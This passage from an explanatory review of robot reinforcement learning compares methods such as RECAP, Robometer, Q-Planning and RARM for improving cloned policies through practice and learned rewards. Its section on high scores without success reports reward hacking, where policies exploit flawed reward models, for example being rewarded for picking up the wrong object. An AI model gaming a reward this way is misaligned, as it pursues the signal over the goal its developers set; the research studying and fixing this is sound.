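The reward helps explain the speed, because discounting makes it worth more the sooner the robot finishes, whereas a cloned policy copies the pace of a person using a hand controller. As with MPAIL2, the comparison doesn't show whether recording more demonstrations would have been a better use of the hours spent supervising practice.

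HIL-SERL uses a pre-trained vision network and human corrections, both of which the RLPD baseline in the MPAIL2 study lacks. Luo and colleagues found the corrections crucial on hard tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still follows this recipe, as it also starts from 20 demonstrations and adds corrections during practice. It uses HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger as baselines on five real tasks.

### Labels for whole attempts

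The company Physical Intelligence uses similar techniques to improve a large cloned model. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Its method, RECAP, fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of one task, then lets it practise while a person corrects some of the attempts.

A person also marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and a fixed formula turns the mark into rewards. Each step before the last gets a reward of -1. The last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative reward if it failed. A value network then learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining.

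The value network makes it possible to judge individual actions. Suppose it predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The *advantage* of the actions in between is the reward they collected plus the change in value:

−50 + (−30) − (−100) = 20

The robot did in 50 steps what the network expected to take 70, so its actions have an advantage of 20 steps. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, RECAP labels those actions "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, with the labels as an extra input. When the robot performs a task after training, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive". This lets the policy train on bad attempts without imitating them later.

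RECAP counts every human correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well. But the team doesn't think corrections alone are enough. Taking over disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies, and a person can't easily improve subtle things such as overall speed.

Practice more than doubled the model's successful completions per hour and roughly halved its failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. Its success rate exceeded 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

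These gains required many practice attempts. For T-shirts and shorts, the team collected 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections. Completions per hour rose by 50%. For cardboard boxes, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with interventions. Completions per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original level after the second. People also had to reset the scene between attempts.

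In one experiment, the team changed the success label for folding a T-shirt so that a fold counted only if the collar faced up. They started from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time, with no new demonstrations or corrections. Because the label specified the goal directly, the team did not need to infer anyone's preference about collars.

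### Reward models for many tasks

A success label records only whether a whole attempt succeeded, and somebody has to supply it. General reward models are designed to remove both limits. They take a video and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the plate", and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed.

For successful recordings, these models can use the same t/T progress labels as TaRL. This formula doesn't work for failed recordings, because a robot may nearly finish and then drop everything. ReWiND, the 2025 model that served as a baseline for FLORA, instead uses partly reversed videos of successes, as TaRL does. These videos can show a gripper carrying a cup back to where it came from, but they never show failures such as the cup slipping and spilling.

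Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, add real failures. Their model, also called Robometer, trains on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. It learns progress from the successful ones, and it also learns to pick the better of two recordings for a given instruction. The pairs come from three sources:

- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances
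- recordings of two different tasks, where only one matches the instruction
- a successful video and a partly reversed copy of it

A failed recording in such a pair doesn't need a progress score, because the model only has to rank it below the successful one. The next table shows what this adds on recordings from scenes outside the training data. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Progress rises steadily in successful videos | Ranks failed, partial and successful attempts correctly |
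| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first column barely changes, so a model can follow successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at recognizing failure. The second column matters more because a robot fails most of the time during practice.

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve π₀, another large cloned policy from Physical Intelligence. π₀ generates each action from random noise. They left π₀ unchanged and used a reinforcement learning method called DSRL to train a small network to choose that noise. Robometer supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, so people only had to reset the scene. The success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes on a single-stage task, and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task.

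With rewards from RoboReward, a competing model, the same procedure reached 55% on the first task and stayed at 20% on the second. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

### Using the robot's own failures

Giridhar and colleagues keep the human success label but use failed attempts more fully. Their method, Q-Planning, leaves the cloned policy frozen and trains a separate Q-function, a network that estimates the total reward that follows an action. The reward is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The Q-function can learn from failed attempts because it only has to predict their outcome.

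At each decision, the cloned policy proposes several short sequences of movements. The robot carries out their weighted average, with weights

w ∝ exp(Q/λ)

where λ sets how strongly the scores count. In simulation, with λ = 1, a sequence with a score of 0.6 gets 1.35 times the weight of one with 0.3. Averaging could in principle blend a left turn and a right turn into a collision, like the toy drone that flew into a tree. On a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks, however, the average reached 99% success, while executing the top-scoring sequence levelled off at 95%.

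On a real two-armed robot, the team began with 100 demonstrations and ran five rounds of 20 attempts.

| Task | Cloned policy | Q-function trained on demonstrations only | Copying the robot's successful attempts | Q-Planning after five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking cups | 40% | 65% | 55% | 90% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 30% | 80% |

The third result column is the most useful comparison because it shows that the robot gained little from repeating only what had already worked. Q-Planning can still choose only movements that the cloned policy proposes, so it can't do a task at which that policy always fails. A person judged every attempt, although the team describes the practice as free of human intervention.

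Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, turn failures into corrections, much like DAgger with trained models in the expert's place. They first train three networks on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. One proposes actions, one predicts what an action will lead to, and one estimates how close the result is to success. After a failed attempt, the method looks for better actions:

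1. For a moment in the failed attempt, find a similar moment in a successful one.
2. Generate several possible actions for the failed moment, steered towards what the policy would do in the successful one.
3. Predict the result of each action and estimate its value.
4. Take the action with the highest value as the corrected label, and retrain the policy on it.

Average success over seven tasks on two robots rose from 40% to 81% with 25 demonstrations per task and two rounds of 20 attempts. People reset the scenes and labelled the outcomes but gave no corrections.

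The team also tested the corrections directly by putting the robot back into 30 failed states and having it carry out one corrected sequence before the ordinary policy resumed. The top-ranked correction led to success 19 times, the middle-ranked one ten times and the lowest-ranked one once, so the ranking helped identify which corrections would work. The ranking has to be good, because policies trained on randomly chosen corrections did worse than policies trained without any, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 63%.

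Chen and colleagues sorted 37 failures by severity. Their method generated usable corrections for all 14 small deviations and ten of the 15 larger ones. It also generated corrections for three of the eight unrecoverable failures, because the networks didn't detect that recovery was impossible. These three failures accounted for about 7% of all the corrections.

A third approach moves the practice into simulation. *F4R* (2026) uses a program to diagnose each failure, then rebuilds the scene in a simulator, where the policy practises before returning to the real robot. On four real tasks, success reached 90% in conditions outside the training data, 18.75 percentage points above cloning with a matched budget, without new corrective demonstrations on the robot.

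### High scores without success

Reward hacking is a risk with general reward models too, because practice reinforces their mistakes. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tried to improve π₀ at stacking cups using Robometer, but success fell from 45% to 5%. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer scored progress at about 0.5 out of 1 before the robot had moved any. Success fell even though the reward also included a human success label.

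On a pouring task, the same model's estimate rose to 0.77 for an attempt that a person had rated 0.4, apparently because the cup was moving correctly.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tried to repair the reward by training it on more failures. They compared four kinds: mistakes made by a person deliberately guiding the arm, the policy's own failed attempts, videos of a person making mistakes by hand, and mistakes simulated in a copy of the scene. Averaged over three tasks, policies trained with the original reward succeeded 40% of the time, and those trained with the repaired rewards between 60% and 73%. Guiding the arm gave the best average, but it led the worst source by only 44 successes to 36 in 60 trials, so the failures that are easier to collect may be good enough.

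Adding 10 of the policy's own failed attempts per task improved the reward model, but adding 20 made it worse than before. The reward model also trained for longer on the larger sets, so either the extra attempts or the longer training could be the cause.

Another remedy is to withhold reward when the estimate is uncertain. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from a single successful demonstration. The robot earns a reward only when a clip matches, with high confidence, a later point in the demonstration than any the robot has reached so far. It therefore can't collect reward by waiting in a promising position or by undoing and repeating a step.

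They compared several reward models on one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth, using the same scoring rule for each. The failed attempt earned 88% as much reward as the successful one under Robometer, 50% under RARM, and 189% under RARM without its confidence test. A single pair of attempts is only an illustration, but RARM also helped when used to train robots. After 30 practice attempts, policies trained with RARM opened a drawer in 19 of 30 trials, picked up an eraser in 17 and passed an object between two arms in 14. Policies trained with only a success signal as reward succeeded in 16, 9 and 5 trials.

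Developers can also limit how far the robot searches. Giridhar and colleagues found that their Q-function was reliable only for movements that resembled its training data. When they added independent random noise to each movement, the Q-function gave some of the jerky results misleadingly high scores, and the robot succeeded no more often than with cloning alone. Smoother noise, or proposals drawn directly from the cloned policy, raised success on the same tasks from 90% to 93%.

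Finding a bad reward before a robot practises with it would be safer, but researchers disagree about how well this works. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models on human-checked recordings and reports that higher accuracy on them leads to better reinforcement learning. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found only a weak relationship. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the robot's eventual success was 0.40, which could be due to chance with so few cases. All their rewards were versions of one model, so there was less variation to detect. The two results are compatible if such tests can identify a broken reward, as they did for the cups, but can't show which of several decent rewards is best.

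### Human time, robot time and the goal

| System | What people do for each task | Robot practice for each task | Where the goal comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | Record 20–30 demonstrations and five minutes of examples, then supervise and correct | Mostly 1–2.5 hours | Examples of success and failure |
| RECAP | Record demonstrations, label and reset attempts, correct some of them | 600–1,920 attempts over two rounds | A success label for each attempt |
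| Robometer with DSRL | Write an instruction and reset the scene | Up to 45 minutes for a single-stage task | The instruction and the pre-trained reward model |
| Q-Planning | Record 100 demonstrations and label attempts | 100 attempts | A success label for each attempt |
| Chen and colleagues' corrections | Record 25 demonstrations, label and reset attempts | 40 attempts | A success label for each attempt |

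The tasks differ too much for these figures to rank the systems. They also leave out work that developers do once for many tasks, such as collecting Robometer's million recordings. Chen and colleagues' robot spent three hours making about 400 general practice attempts before it started on any particular task.

Robometer requires the least human work, but its reward failed on the cups. Fixing the reward took new examples of failure for each task, and a person had to rate most of them.

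### Is a progress model inverse reinforcement learning?

In HIL-SERL, RECAP and Q-Planning, people specify the goal by labelling success, and the demonstrations only help the robot reach it. General reward models are harder to distinguish from IRL because they do learn a reward from recordings of successful behaviour. Liang and colleagues draw a practical distinction between their work and IRL, which is that most IRL methods need new expert demonstrations for every task.

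There is a good argument that this is IRL in all but name. Demonstrations go in, a reward comes out, and a robot trains on it. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues list IRL, ranking-based methods and measures of progress together as ways of learning rewards from demonstrations. The mathematics is close too. Suppose an expert wants to finish quickly, so that every step costs 1. At step t of a demonstration with T steps, the total still to come is −(T − t), and the progress label is

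t/T = 1 − (T − t)/T

Progress is therefore the expert's value function on a different scale. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* uses the same connection when it trains a network to predict how many steps remain and derives both a reward and a success detector from that prediction. Labelling every successful demonstration as steady progress also assumes that the expert acts competently, and IRL makes similar assumptions about how experts behave. A model that must rank successful demonstrations above failed attempts resembles a discriminator.

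However, the developer chose the penalty of 1 per step before seeing any demonstrations. The model learns from the recordings what progress looks like, but the recordings can't change the goal attributed to the expert. In strict IRL, including adversarial versions such as MPAIL2, the demonstrations also shape that goal.

In the coffee cup example, IRL inferred the laptop penalty from how rarely the person took route A. A progress model gives all ten trips a final score of 1, including the one past the laptop, and its labels for each route would be the same if the person had gone past the laptop nine times out of ten. Under RECAP's reward, a successful trip totals −3 along route A and −5 along route B, so a robot that practised enough would learn to carry the coffee past the laptop.

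A developer could prevent this by marking every trip past the laptop as a failure, as the Physical Intelligence team did with the collars. But someone would first have to notice the preference and state it, and IRL is supposed to save that work.
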